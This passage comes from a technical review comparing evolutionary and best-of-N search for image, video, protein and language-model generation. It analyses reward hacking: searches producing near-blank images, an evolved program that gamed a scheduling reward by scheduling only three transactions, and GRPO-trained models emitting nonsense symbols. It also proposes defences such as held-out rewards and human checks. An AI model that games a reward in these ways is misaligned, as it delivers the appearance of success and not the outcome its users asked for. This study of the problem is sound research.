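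Jajal and colleagues use these runs to recommend genetic algorithms for short searches and evolution strategies for long ones. SNES kept improving for longer, but CoSyNE never fell behind, so anyone who wants only the single highest reward has no clear reason to switch to SNES within 50 rounds.

They also compared methods at matched running time instead of a matched number of rounds. This test included the particle method SVDD.

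| Method | ImageReward at matched running time |
|---|---|
| CoSyNE | 1.78 |
| SNES | 1.74 |
| SVDD | 1.72 |
| PGPE | 1.68 |
| Zero-order | 1.66 |
| Best-of-2,500 | 1.37 |

SNES is only 0.04 behind CoSyNE here, compared with 0.15 after 15 rounds, which fits its steadier progress in the long runs.

The best-of-N result looks wrong, because the best of 2,500 images scored 1.37 while the best of 240 scored 1.49. If both experiments used the same prompts and generator, the expected best score can't fall as N grows, since adding images to a set never lowers its maximum. Matching by running time explains why best-of-N got as many as 2,500 images, but not why the best of them scored lower.

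Dividing the running times in this comparison by the evaluation counts also gives different times per evaluation for different methods, which is odd because the searches do nearly all the same work on each image. Different sampler settings, a different set of prompts or a mistake in the baseline could each cause this.

Going from 240 to 2,500 draws should raise the expected best by 0.70 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.54, best-of-2,500 would reach almost 1.9. Extrapolating instead from the small difference between the two studies' results for 240 and 400 draws gives only about 1.6. CoSyNE's 1.78 lies between these estimates, so we can't tell from this comparison whether CoSyNE beats best-of-N at equal running time. The evidence at equal numbers of evaluations is much better.

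### Stronger and distilled generators

CoSyNE's lead over best-of-N shrank on newer image models. Jajal and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3 and a version of PixArt-α distilled into a latent consistency model, again using 15 rounds and the Open Image Preferences prompts.

| Generator | Reward | Best-of-N | Zero-order | CoSyNE | SNES | PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReward | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.37 |
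| Stable Diffusion 3 | ImageReward | 1.72 | 1.75 | 1.82 | 1.77 | 1.67 |
| PixArt-α, distilled | ImageReward | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.69 | 1.68 | 1.65 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP score (×100) | 39.1 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 39.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP score (×100) | 39.0 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 39.9 | 38.4 |
| PixArt-α, distilled | CLIP score (×100) | 38.8 | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 | 38.7 |

On ImageReward, CoSyNE's lead over best-of-N fell from 0.20 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.10 with Stable Diffusion 3. The drop seems to come mostly from the reward's ceiling near 2. On DrawBench, the highest score for any prompt was between 1.95 and 2.00 with every method. Best-of-N already averages 1.72 on Stable Diffusion 3, which leaves only 0.28 for a better search to gain. CoSyNE closed 36% of that gap, close to the 39% it closed on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

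The CLIP scores confirm this, because they were not close to a ceiling. CoSyNE led by 1.6 points on both versions of Stable Diffusion, so the stronger model was no harder to search.

On PixArt-α, by contrast, CoSyNE led best-of-N by just 0.02 on ImageReward, about what best-of-N would gain from another 120 draws, and by 0.4 points on CLIP score. The ceiling can't explain these small leads, since best-of-N scored lower on PixArt-α than on Stable Diffusion 3. Jajal and colleagues suspect that some property of the model or its noise space is responsible, and ask whether developers could train models that are easier to search.

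Distillation doesn't always have this effect. On SDXL-Lightning, another distilled model, Schweiger and colleagues found that CMA-ES and Trust-Region Search still beat best-of-N by 0.13 and 0.12. The sampler may explain the difference. They ran SDXL-Lightning deterministically, whereas latent consistency models usually add fresh noise between steps. If Jajal and colleagues used the usual sampler for PixArt-α, that noise could have weakened their searches, as it weakened Trust-Region Search. Running PixArt-α with the noise between steps held fixed would test this explanation.

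A better generator can help as much as a better search method. Switching from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 3 raised best-of-N's ImageReward by 0.23, slightly more than CoSyNE's lead on the older model. The switch did not raise the best CLIP score, so the benefit depends on the reward.

Jajal and colleagues also applied their search to a model tuned with DPO. A tuned model's images score higher even without search, so if the reward has a maximum, there is less room for one search method to beat another.

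### Time, memory and gradient methods

Jajal and colleagues found that a round of evolutionary search took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long as a round of best-of-N or zero-order search. CoSyNE scores 1.5 times as many images per round, which probably accounts for most of its extra time. The evolutionary methods also used up to 1.5 times as much memory. Jajal and colleagues attribute CoSyNE's higher memory use to storing the whole population, but 16 noise vectors for Stable Diffusion 1.5 take up only about one megabyte, so generating more images at once is a more plausible cause.

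Schweiger and colleagues found even smaller differences when every search processed 20 images at a time:

| Method, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReward | Seconds per prompt | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, no search | −0.16 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Best-of-N | 1.44 | 208 | 15.6 |
| Zero-order | 1.50 | 215 | 15.6 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 1.56 | 227 | 15.7 |
| Trust-Region Search | 1.62 | 227 | 15.6 |
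| OC-Flow, a gradient method | 0.42 | 335 | 25.5 |

Choosing the next noise vectors takes far less time than generating and scoring images, so on a single GPU, methods that use the same number of evaluations take nearly the same time to run.

Gradient methods need more memory, and they are also slower when the user wants many images. In that case, Jajal and colleagues report that evolutionary methods took 72% to 80% less time per step than DNO. DNO improves each image separately, so its time per step grows with the number of images. For one image, a DNO step takes one forward and one backward pass through the generator, while a round of evolutionary search still generates at least 16 images.

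Jajal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is badly suited to long searches and that gradient-based methods will reach higher rewards given enough time. DNO needed more than 100 steps to catch up, whereas the evolutionary runs lasted about 50. They suggest using evolutionary search where computation is scarce, such as image generation on a phone, and gradient methods where it is plentiful, such as drug discovery. But many rewards used in drug discovery have no usable gradient.

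### Which search to use

For a budget of a few hundred images on one GPU, CoSyNE and Trust-Region Search perform best against random draws. Both start with ordinary random noise vectors, so a short run loses little compared with best-of-N. SNES and PGPE are poor choices for a 15-round run if they start around a single vector.

Best-of-N is safer when a search would have to adapt many coordinates from very few scores. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the cross-entropy method did worse than best-of-N when it searched all frequencies with 10 candidates per round. Best-of-N can also be better when a small change to an image makes it pass or fail. For example, ZeNO did worse than best-of-N on prompts about the positions of objects.

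SNES starts slowly but can catch up in longer runs. If the reward and generator are differentiable and fit in memory, a gradient method such as DNO is likely to outperform both evolutionary search and best-of-N.

Having many GPUs favours best-of-N, because adaptive searches must run their rounds in order. Suppose a user has 20 GPUs and wants one image from Stable Diffusion 1.5. At the speeds in the table above, best-of-400 would take about 10 seconds, with each GPU generating 20 images. Trust-Region Search could spread each round of 20 images over the GPUs, but 20 rounds would still take about 50 seconds. Best-of-N could generate about 1,900 images in that time, which would raise its ImageReward to between 1.5 and 1.7. Trust-Region Search reached 1.62, so the two would be roughly level, and more GPUs would put best-of-N ahead.

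This advantage disappears if the user has many prompts, because each GPU can then run a search on a different prompt without waiting for the others.

If the user wants many images for one prompt, the medians matter more than the best scores. CoSyNE's final images had a median ImageReward of 1.38 on DrawBench, compared with 0.38 for best-of-N. The second figure understates best-of-N because it comes from one batch of 16 random images. A user who wanted 16 images would keep the best 16 of all 240, and their median would be about 0.8 if scores were normally distributed. CoSyNE would still be well ahead, but PGPE (0.92) would be only slightly ahead and SNES (0.78) would not be ahead at all.

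An evolution strategy can also produce more images after the search ends by drawing new noise vectors from its search distribution, with one generator run per image. CoSyNE has no such distribution, so extra images require more crossover and mutation. Images from either method tend to look alike, because their noise vectors lie close together or share many numbers. The best 16 of 240 random images come from independent noise vectors, so best-of-N is better when the user wants to choose between different compositions.

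## Reward hacking and loss of diversity

A reward only approximates what the user wants. Reward hacking happens when a search raises the reward without producing the improvement the user hoped for. Best-of-N can hack a reward, but an adaptive search can do so to a greater degree with the same number of evaluations.

### How adaptive search finds rare flaws

Best-of-N returns ordinary samples of the model, so best-of-400 will return a one-in-a-million flawed image at most 0.04% of the time.

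An adaptive search can reach a flawed, high-reward image in stages. Suppose the image differs from an ordinary one in four ways, each of which raises the reward a little, and a new candidate has a 3.2% chance of gaining the next change if its parent has the earlier ones. About one random draw in a million would then have all four changes. A search with four rounds of 100 candidates has a 96% chance of finding the next change in each round, and an 85% chance of finding all four.

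Adaptive search finds mistakes in the reward the same way it finds rare good images. A method that is better at finding such images will therefore tend to be better at finding those mistakes, as long as the search can approach them gradually.

An adaptive search can also reach noise that the model would almost never sample, such as noise with a strong pattern across the whole image. The resulting images may be strange, and a learned reward is least reliable on images unlike its training data.

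Reward-hacked images can also look normal. Schweiger and colleagues show images from Trust-Region Search that got high scores from ImageReward or HPSv2 but missed the main idea of the prompt or had things in the wrong place.

### Nearly blank images

The clearest case of reward hacking comes from Jajal and colleagues, who used PGPE to search for small JPEG files. The table compares searching the noise directly with searching for rotations of a fixed noise vector, using the average size of the smallest file for each DrawBench prompt after 15 rounds.

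| Method | Searching the noise (kB) | Searching transformations (kB) |
|---|---|---|
| CoSyNE | 39.5 | 38.7 |
| SNES | 71.3 | 57.8 |
| PGPE | 88.3 | 18.3 |

A typical random image was about 105 kB, and the smallest of 240 was 66.9 kB. PGPE reached 18.3 kB with images of nearly a single colour, which left out the content of the prompt. Its population averaged 20.2 kB, so the whole search distribution had moved to such images.

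Someone who asks for a small file presumably still wants the picture they described. But the reward measures only file size, so a blank image scores well. When the reward was ImageReward, which penalises blank images, PGPE's search over transformations reached 1.28, less than best-of-N.

Jajal and colleagues do not explain why only PGPE did this. Neither the transformations nor PGPE can be the whole cause, because CoSyNE reached about the same file size with and without the transformations, and PGPE had the largest files of all when it searched the noise directly.

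I suspect the size of PGPE's steps is responsible. The search changes the entries of a matrix A, but only the rotation part of A affects the noise. Doubling every entry of A leaves the rotation the same, so a step's effect depends on its size relative to A. If A's entries are small, a modest step can rotate the noise a long way. The same step would hardly move a noise vector of length 128.

CoSyNE rearranges numbers from its first population and adds small mutations rather than stepping in an estimated direction, so it cannot keep moving towards blank outputs once its candidates have become alike. SNES follows an estimated direction, but its steps are proportional to its spread, which starts small. Running PGPE with several learning rates and recording how far the noise rotates would test this explanation.

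It is also puzzling that a rotation can blank out an image. Stable Diffusion 1.5's noise has four numbers at each of 4,096 grid points. If the same 4-by-4 rotation acts at every point, the search has only six free parameters, and the rotated noise is statistically like any other Gaussian noise, so we would expect ordinary images.

If each point has its own rotation, the search can make all 4,096 groups of four numbers point in the same direction. One channel would then average about 1.9, while a random channel's average is typically within about 0.016 of zero. The whole vector would still have its usual length. The blank images therefore suggest that the rotation varied across the image, although the description of the method does not specify this.

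CoSyNE's images may also have lost detail, since its files were less than 40% of the usual size. Jajal and colleagues checked every image from the best method for each reward and mention only minor or isolated cases of hacking for the other rewards. But a plain background would make a file much smaller without looking like an obvious failure. Whether that counts as hacking depends on whether the user wanted a detailed background.

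### Scores that the search did not use

One way to detect reward hacking is to score the results with metrics the search didn't use. For example, He et al. used VideoReward to search for better videos, then scored the chosen videos with VBench and VBench 2.0, two collections of tests for video generators.

| Video model | Score | No search | Best-of-N | Particle sampling | EvoSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
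| Wan 1.3B | Changes over time | 13.2 | 15.4 | 13.2 | 16.5 |
| Wan 1.3B | Following long prompts | 16.8 | 13.7 | 12.7 | 15.5 |
| Wan 1.3B | Realistic people | 83.0 | 87.6 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Wan 1.3B | Unusual combinations | 38.1 | 44.7 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Wan 1.3B | Physics | 64.4 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 57.5 |
| Wan 1.3B | Aesthetics | 64.0 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| HunyuanVideo | Changes over time | 8.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
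| HunyuanVideo | Following long prompts | 16.1 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 14.9 |
| HunyuanVideo | Realistic people | 90.3 | 91.3 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| HunyuanVideo | Unusual combinations | 47.9 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 51.4 |
| HunyuanVideo | Physics | 56.1 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 61.5 |
| HunyuanVideo | Aesthetics | 66.3 | 66.3 | 65.6 | 66.8 |

All three searches made both models worse at following long prompts (at least 150 words). This is the most consistent sign that VideoReward is an incomplete measure. Physics scores also fell in five of the six combinations of search and model, including EvoSearch on Wan.

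Wherever EvoSearch lowered a score, best-of-N and particle sampling lowered it more. EvoSearch raised the average of the six scores by 2.1 points on Wan and 1.9 on HunyuanVideo. Best-of-N raised the average by 0.5 on Wan but lowered it by 1.7 on HunyuanVideo, and particle sampling lowered it on both.

An adaptive search doesn't always hack the reward more than best-of-N does. EvoSearch runs for only a few rounds, and its mutations roughly preserve the variance of the starting noise, so it probably stays close to the videos the model normally makes. Best-of-N chooses only from ordinary samples, but this gives little protection if the model's ordinary videos often break the laws of physics.

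Some of these differences may be due to chance. The physics scores all match fractions with small denominators, such as 29/45 for Wan without search and 23/40 for Wan with EvoSearch. If each score comes from fewer than 100 videos, it could easily be off by five points or more. The three drops on Wan are also not independent, because all three are measured against the same score for Wan without search. If that score was high by chance, every search method would seem to make the physics worse.

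Cho and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Initialization with Dual-Guided Inversion for Flow-Based Inverse Problem Solvers*, found that search could fail to help even when it produced no strange outputs. They studied image restoration, in which a flow model tries to recover one particular photograph from incomplete or damaged data, without access to the original.

In the search experiment, the model reconstructed animal faces from a small number of measurements. Random search tried between 2 and 32 noise vectors, and zero-order search ran for one to five rounds. The rewards were NIQE and CLIPIQA, two programs that estimate an image's quality without comparing it to an original.

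More search did not noticeably improve PSNR, which measures pixel errors, or LPIPS, which measures how different two images look. A few settings scored slightly higher than Cho and Kim's method on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, but took more computation.

The likely cause is that a picture of a cat can be sharp and attractive without matching the original. The reconstructions could have been improved, since Cho and Kim's method, which builds the starting noise from a similar photograph and the measurements, raised PSNR from 20.3 to 22.7 decibels. A better reward for search might check how well the reconstruction reproduces the measurements, although the solver already enforces this to some extent.

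In their molecule experiments, Schweiger and colleagues also measured stability, which the search did not use. Without search, 88.3% of the generated molecules were stable. This fell to 84.2% with best-of-N, 84.5% with diagonal CMA-ES and 85.7% with Trust-Region Search. Trust-Region Search also came closest to the target properties, so here too the stronger search reduced stability no more than best-of-N did.

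### Variety within one run

Search can reduce variety both among the final candidates of one run and among the winners of separate runs. Variety among the final candidates matters to someone who wants to choose from several images after one search.

In Jajal and colleagues' experiments, the rewards in CoSyNE's population soon became nearly equal, while those in SNES's population stayed spread out. But the spread of rewards is a weak measure of visual diversity.

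One problem is that CoSyNE and SNES treat bad candidates differently. CoSyNE discards them, which reduces the spread of rewards in its population even if the surviving images differ. SNES draws new candidates every round, including some bad ones.

The noise vectors may not differ much from one another. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, two SNES candidates are about 18 units apart if the spread is 0.1, compared with 181 for unrelated vectors. Two CoSyNE children copied from the same parent, with separate mutations of size 0.1, are also about 18 units apart.

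The images give better evidence. On both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3, the images CoSyNE produced for a given prompt looked alike. Jajal and colleagues also saw this with SNES, but less often.

Ye and colleagues measured visual variety as the average LPIPS distance between pairs of images. As the aesthetic score rose, particle methods lost variety early, while Spectral Evolution Search kept more of it at similar scores. But its images must also become less varied eventually, because the variance of its search distribution falls steadily during the search.

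### Variety across separate runs

Variety among the winners of different runs matters to someone who runs a search many times, for example to make a collection of images or a set of candidate proteins. The collection can be varied even if the candidates within each run become nearly identical, as long as the runs converge on different outputs.

He et al. generated ten images for each of ten DrawBench prompts, with 100 times the usual computation. They measured variety by the distance between the images' CLIP features. EvoSearch scored 1.34, particle sampling 0.94 and best-of-N 0.62.

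Best-of-N had the least variety even though its runs are independent. With a large N, every run can end up with the same kind of image, as Ma and colleagues found on ImageNet. EvoSearch's mutations may preserve variety by keeping each run near its own starting point, much as zero-order search does.

This experiment is small and its rewards are hard to interpret, so the diversity result needs repeating with more prompts. Best-of-N averaged an ImageReward of only 0.16, while other studies get above 1.4 with a few hundred images, possibly because the scores are on a different scale.

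Adaptive search looks worse in the protein experiments. Schweiger and colleagues ran a separate search for each protein and clustered the designable results by structural similarity. The table shows the number of clusters divided by the number of designable proteins, and the average similarity between pairs of proteins on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Clusters per protein, 50 residues | Clusters per protein, 100 residues | Similarity, 50 residues | Similarity, 100 residues |
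|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Best-of-N | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Zero-order | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Trust-Region Search | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Diagonal CMA-ES produced the least varied proteins at both lengths. It starts every search from the centre of the noise space and may then move towards whichever structures are easiest to fold. Zero-order search produced the most varied proteins of any search method, probably because each run stays near a different random vector.

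The figures without search make the searches appear to have removed more variety than they did. Few proteins generated without search are designable, and a handful of proteins will rarely share a cluster. For the same reason, the ratio of clusters to designable proteins tends to fall as a method produces more designable proteins, even if it finds just as many distinct structures.

The number of clusters also doesn't show how evenly the proteins fill them. At 50 residues, best-of-N and Trust-Region Search had similar ratios, but the largest cluster held 37% of the proteins from best-of-N and 18% of those from Trust-Region Search. When the sampler added fresh noise at every step, these shares rose to 68% and 54%. The choice of sampler therefore affected variety at least as much as the choice between these two searches.

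Search also made the short proteins more like known ones. The average similarity to the closest structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of measured structures, rose from 0.70 without search to 0.85 with best-of-N and 0.92 with CMA-ES. This could be mild reward hacking, because the network that predicts folding was trained on known proteins and may score familiar structures higher. For proteins with 100 residues, CMA-ES still increased the similarity, but best-of-N did not.

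### Defences

Ye and colleagues argue that searching only the low frequencies of the noise prevents reward hacking, because it blocks the fine, barely visible changes that gradient methods use to raise a score. In their ablation, the cross-entropy method reached an aesthetic score of 5.84 when it searched the high frequencies and 6.49 when it searched the low ones. A black-box search with 200 evaluations therefore seems to gain little from fine detail anyway, at least with this reward. But Klein's hill climbing raised ImageReward through tiny changes, so the restriction could help a search that takes many small steps.

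Low-frequency search can't prevent large, smooth flaws, such as a blank background or an overall colour that a reward favours, because these are low-frequency features too.

A more general defence is to keep the search close to the model's own distribution. The molecule results support this, since only 68% of molecules from the gradient method OC-Flow were stable, compared with at least 84% for every search over the noise. Keeping the noise on the Gaussian shell is not enough, because PGPE's blank images came from noise of the correct length. Checking the average of each channel would catch noise with a strong overall colour, and more thorough tests could look for other patterns. These defences do not help against flaws that are common in the model's ordinary outputs.

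Combining several rewards helps if they have different flaws. A blank image has a small file but should score badly on matching the prompt. It can still win if file size has too much weight. Suppose the combined reward is ImageReward minus w times the file size in kB. A blank image with an ImageReward of −2 and a size of 18 kB will beat a good image with an ImageReward of 1 and a size of 60 kB whenever w is above about 0.07. It is safer to set a minimum ImageReward and look for the smallest file among the images that meet it.

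More rewards don't guarantee better results, since ImageReward alone did better than a combination of three rewards on T2I-CompBench.

Held-out rewards can reveal hacking, as they did in the video experiments, but they need to be independent of the reward that guides the search. Many popular image rewards are not independent of one another. PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices, and the aesthetic score is a small network that takes CLIP's features as input, so an image that exploits a flaw in CLIP may score too high on all three. A held-out reward also stops being independent if the user keeps adjusting the search until that score improves.

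Early stopping limits how far a search can move from the model's ordinary outputs. The evidence for it is mostly indirect, such as the drop in variety in Ma and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. But PGPE produced blank images after only 15 rounds, so a fixed limit that is safe for one method may be far too high for another. It makes more sense to track a held-out reward and stop when it starts to fall.

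Human checks are the most direct defence against reward hacking in images and videos, and they take little time if people look only at the selected outputs. Jajal and colleagues found PGPE's blank images by looking at them, although those images had the highest rewards in the experiment. Subtler problems need a more careful comparison, such as the separate human ratings of motion and prompt match for EvoSearch's videos. The equivalent check for a protein is to make it in a laboratory and measure its structure.

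## Evolving text answers and model weights

A language model has no single noise vector to search. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then draws one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that this amounts to adding fresh random numbers to the logits at every step. We could collect all those numbers in one long vector z, and the answer would again be a function f(z). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, z would need 50 million numbers for a 500-token answer.

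Local search over such a vector would hardly work. Tokens are discrete, so most small changes to z leave the text unchanged. When a change does replace a token, the model continues from different text, and the rest of the answer can change completely. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it needs only independent answers.

Researchers have therefore applied evolution to the written answers themselves and to the model's weights, which are continuous numbers like image noise.

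### Letting the model rewrite its answers

Mind Evolution, which Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, is a genetic algorithm in which a language model performs crossover and mutation. The tasks are mostly planning problems, such as a five-day trip with a fixed budget and a Japanese dinner. One round works like this:

1. A program checks each plan in the population, gives it a score and lists in words which requirements it breaks.
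2. The algorithm draws up to five parents, favouring plans with high scores.
3. The language model, playing a critic, reads the parents and the program's comments and suggests corrections.
4. The same model, playing an author, writes one new plan.
5. Critic and author revise the new plan three more times.

The algorithm keeps four separate populations, called islands, and regularly copies the best plans from one to the next. Every third round, it restarts the two weakest islands with strong plans from all four. About one new plan in six starts without parents, so some random search continues. Ten rounds produce at most 800 plans.

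Lee and colleagues compared this with best-of-N and sequential revision. Best-of-N generated up to 800 independent plans and stopped at the first correct one. Sequential revision revised 10 plans separately, for 80 turns each. All three methods used Gemini 1.5 Flash. StegPoet, the last task in the table, asks for a poem or story that hides a coded message. Costs are averages per problem at October 2024 prices.

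| Task | One answer | Best-of-N | Sequential revision | Mind Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 5.6% | 55.6% ($0.47) | 82.8% ($2.75) | 95.6% ($0.29) |
| Trip planning | 20.6% | 77.2% ($0.10) | 74.4% ($3.23) | 96.2% ($0.17) |
| Meeting planning | 20.8% | 69.4% ($0.39) | 62.0% ($2.53) | 85.0% ($0.52) |
| StegPoet | 0% | 1.0% ($0.19) | 19.8% ($3.20) | 46.5% ($0.33) |

Mind Evolution cost more than best-of-N on three of the four tasks, but best-of-N would probably not have matched its results with a somewhat larger budget. If every TravelPlanner problem had the average success rate of 5.6%, 800 draws would solve practically all of them. Since 44% remained unsolved, many of these must have less than a one in several hundred chance of a correct plan per draw. Gemini 1.5 Flash is far weaker than current models, though, and evolution would add less to a model that writes correct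 plans more often.

### What written feedback adds

Lee and colleagues also ran Mind Evolution on TravelPlanner with most of its parts removed, then put them back one at a time.

| Version of Mind Evolution | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 46.1% |
| With the critic | 71.1% |
| With task-specific instructions for the critic | 76.1% |
| With the checking program's written comments | 91.1% |
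| With the model choosing varied plans for restarted islands | 95.6% |

With scores only, evolution did worse than best-of-N. Its advantage came from the critic and the comments. A score ranks two plans, and a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information. A comment such as "the same restaurant appears on days 2 and 4" identifies the line to change, so it serves much the same purpose as a gradient.

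The comments also gave Mind Evolution information that best-of-N never received. TravelPlanner has unstated rules, such as the rule that a trip must end in the city where it began, and Lee and colleagues suspect that these unstated rules explain best-of-N's poor result there. Stating all the rules in the prompt would show how much of the gap is due to the search.

### Evolving programs on a matched budget

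Most of the 2026 studies that match budgets are about programs rather than plans. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve use a language model to edit programs, run each new program to score it, and keep the good ones for further editing.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared three methods, with a budget of $20 each, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A simple method that shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts are rough.

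How people set up the problem mattered more than the search. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated one of the nine problems, all three methods improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482. With expert hints in the prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published circle packing in all three runs, compared with one of three without them.

Comparing methods by the number of programs they generate, rather than by computation, also favours evolution. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, using 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. An evolutionary prompt contains the program under revision and some earlier ones, so each new program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, about a sixth as many.

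When evolution and independent sampling used the same number of tokens, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and slightly lower in one of those 12. The other three combinations were all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Evolution's best score was 23% to 28% higher on that problem.

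Oved and colleagues say that evolution's usual margin over sampling is often an accounting artifact, but counting tokens instead of programs lowered its average advantage only from 9% to 7%. Order statistics predict a small change, since six times as many draws seldom raise the best score much. A 5% lead is also not always small. On circle packing, where two systems led by 4%, record holders compete over the eighth decimal place. Evolution was also still improving when the comparison ended, whereas sampling had nearly levelled off.

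On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, a flaw in the reward let one evolutionary system score five times as high as independent sampling with a program that scheduled only three of them. Once Oved and colleagues required every transaction to appear, the lead fell to 2%. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick, because selection had kept copying it.

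In an earlier paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same group found that the ranking of evolutionary systems changes with the total budget and with how it is split between more runs and longer runs. A comparison at a single budget can therefore mislead even if the budget is counted correctly.

A much simpler evolutionary search can be enough. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) repeatedly ask a model for 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far and continue from the highest-scoring one. This is zero-order search with a language model making the mutations. With the same number of model calls, the method beat repeated sampling on circle packing and Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, and tied with it on a third problem. Its circle packing set a record among published methods after 14 rounds of 512 edits.

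On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues also tried keeping several good programs, showing the model more than one parent, using separate populations and adding each program's printed output to the prompt. None of these improved the result. Feedback did help in Mind Evolution, but there the comments on a travel plan identify a broken rule, while a program's printed output doesn't necessarily show how to improve the program.

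### Evolution strategies on model weights

Researchers have also compared random and adaptive search over model weights, which form a long vector of continuous numbers. This is training rather than inference-time alignment, because it changes the weights.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned whole language models with an evolution strategy in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. Each round makes 30 copies of the model and adds different Gaussian noise to each copy's weights θ. Every copy answers the training questions, always choosing the most likely token, so differences in reward come only from the weights. The method then subtracts the mean from each reward, divides by the standard deviation and makes the usual evolution-strategy update. To save memory, it stores only a random seed for each copy and regenerates the noise from it.

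The main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The baselines were PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that use gradients to make answers that earn high rewards more likely. All methods had the same number of training evaluations.

| Model | Untrained on the task | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
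| Qwen2.5, 0.5B parameters | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Surprisingly, 30 candidates are enough even with billions of parameters. If the reward were linear, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be only about 0.00007 for the 7B model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that so few candidates suffice because fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension.

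They also report less reward hacking with the evolution strategy than with GRPO. When short answers were rewarded, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced a few nonsensical symbols unless a penalty kept them close to the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy didn't do this in any run, even without a penalty. They attribute this to the strategy maximising the average reward across many models with slightly different weights, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights adds little to the average.

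Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, which compared the same evolution strategy with another implementation of GRPO. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. On Countdown with the 1.5B Qwen model, GRPO reached 56.4% and the evolution strategy 53.0%. That GRPO score is nearly four times the one Qiu and colleagues reported, so the evolution strategy's earlier lead may be largely due to a weak baseline.

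The evolution strategy also damaged other skills. As training on Countdown continued, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 10% from its best value, while GRPO's stayed stable. After 500 rounds, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

Part of the explanation is that, with 30 candidates and 1.5 billion weights, only about one part in 50 million of each step's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest is random movement, which doesn't harm the trained task but may harm other tasks.

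### RandOpt

Gan and Isola (2026) removed the adaptation altogether. Their method, RandOpt, appears in *Neural Thickets* and has four steps:

1. Draw up to 5,000 random changes to the model's weights.
2. Score each changed model on about 200 training questions.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. For each new question, let all 50 answer and return the most common answer.

Gan and Isola describe the training phase as "essentially Best-of-N in weight-space". All 5,000 models are independent, so with enough GPUs the search takes no longer than scoring one model. On 200 GPUs, a run with 2,000 models took 3.2 minutes.

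For random guessing to work, good models must be common near the original one. Gan and Isola measure this with the solution density,

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the model's score on a task, ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001 in each weight, and m is the required improvement. It is the success rate of a single draw, like q in the formula for best-of-N.

The density rose steadily with model size in the Qwen2.5 family. At m = 0, it counts every changed model that does at least as well as the original. As the models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this density rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. It also rose when Gan and Isola required a real improvement, such as five points, which suggests that the trend is not only due to larger models tolerating noise better. Noise tolerance alone would raise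 the density at m = 0 without producing better models. The changed models that gained most on one task tended to lose on others.

The next table compares RandOpt with other methods at equal training computation. RandOpt scored 5,000 models once, while the evolution strategy scored 30 models in each of 167 rounds.

| Model and task | Original | GRPO | Evolution strategy | Evolution strategy, 50 votes | RandOpt, 50 votes |
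|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1% | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | 39.9% | 48.4% | 42.6% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | 10.0% | 32.6% | 55.6% | 61.9% | 58.4% |
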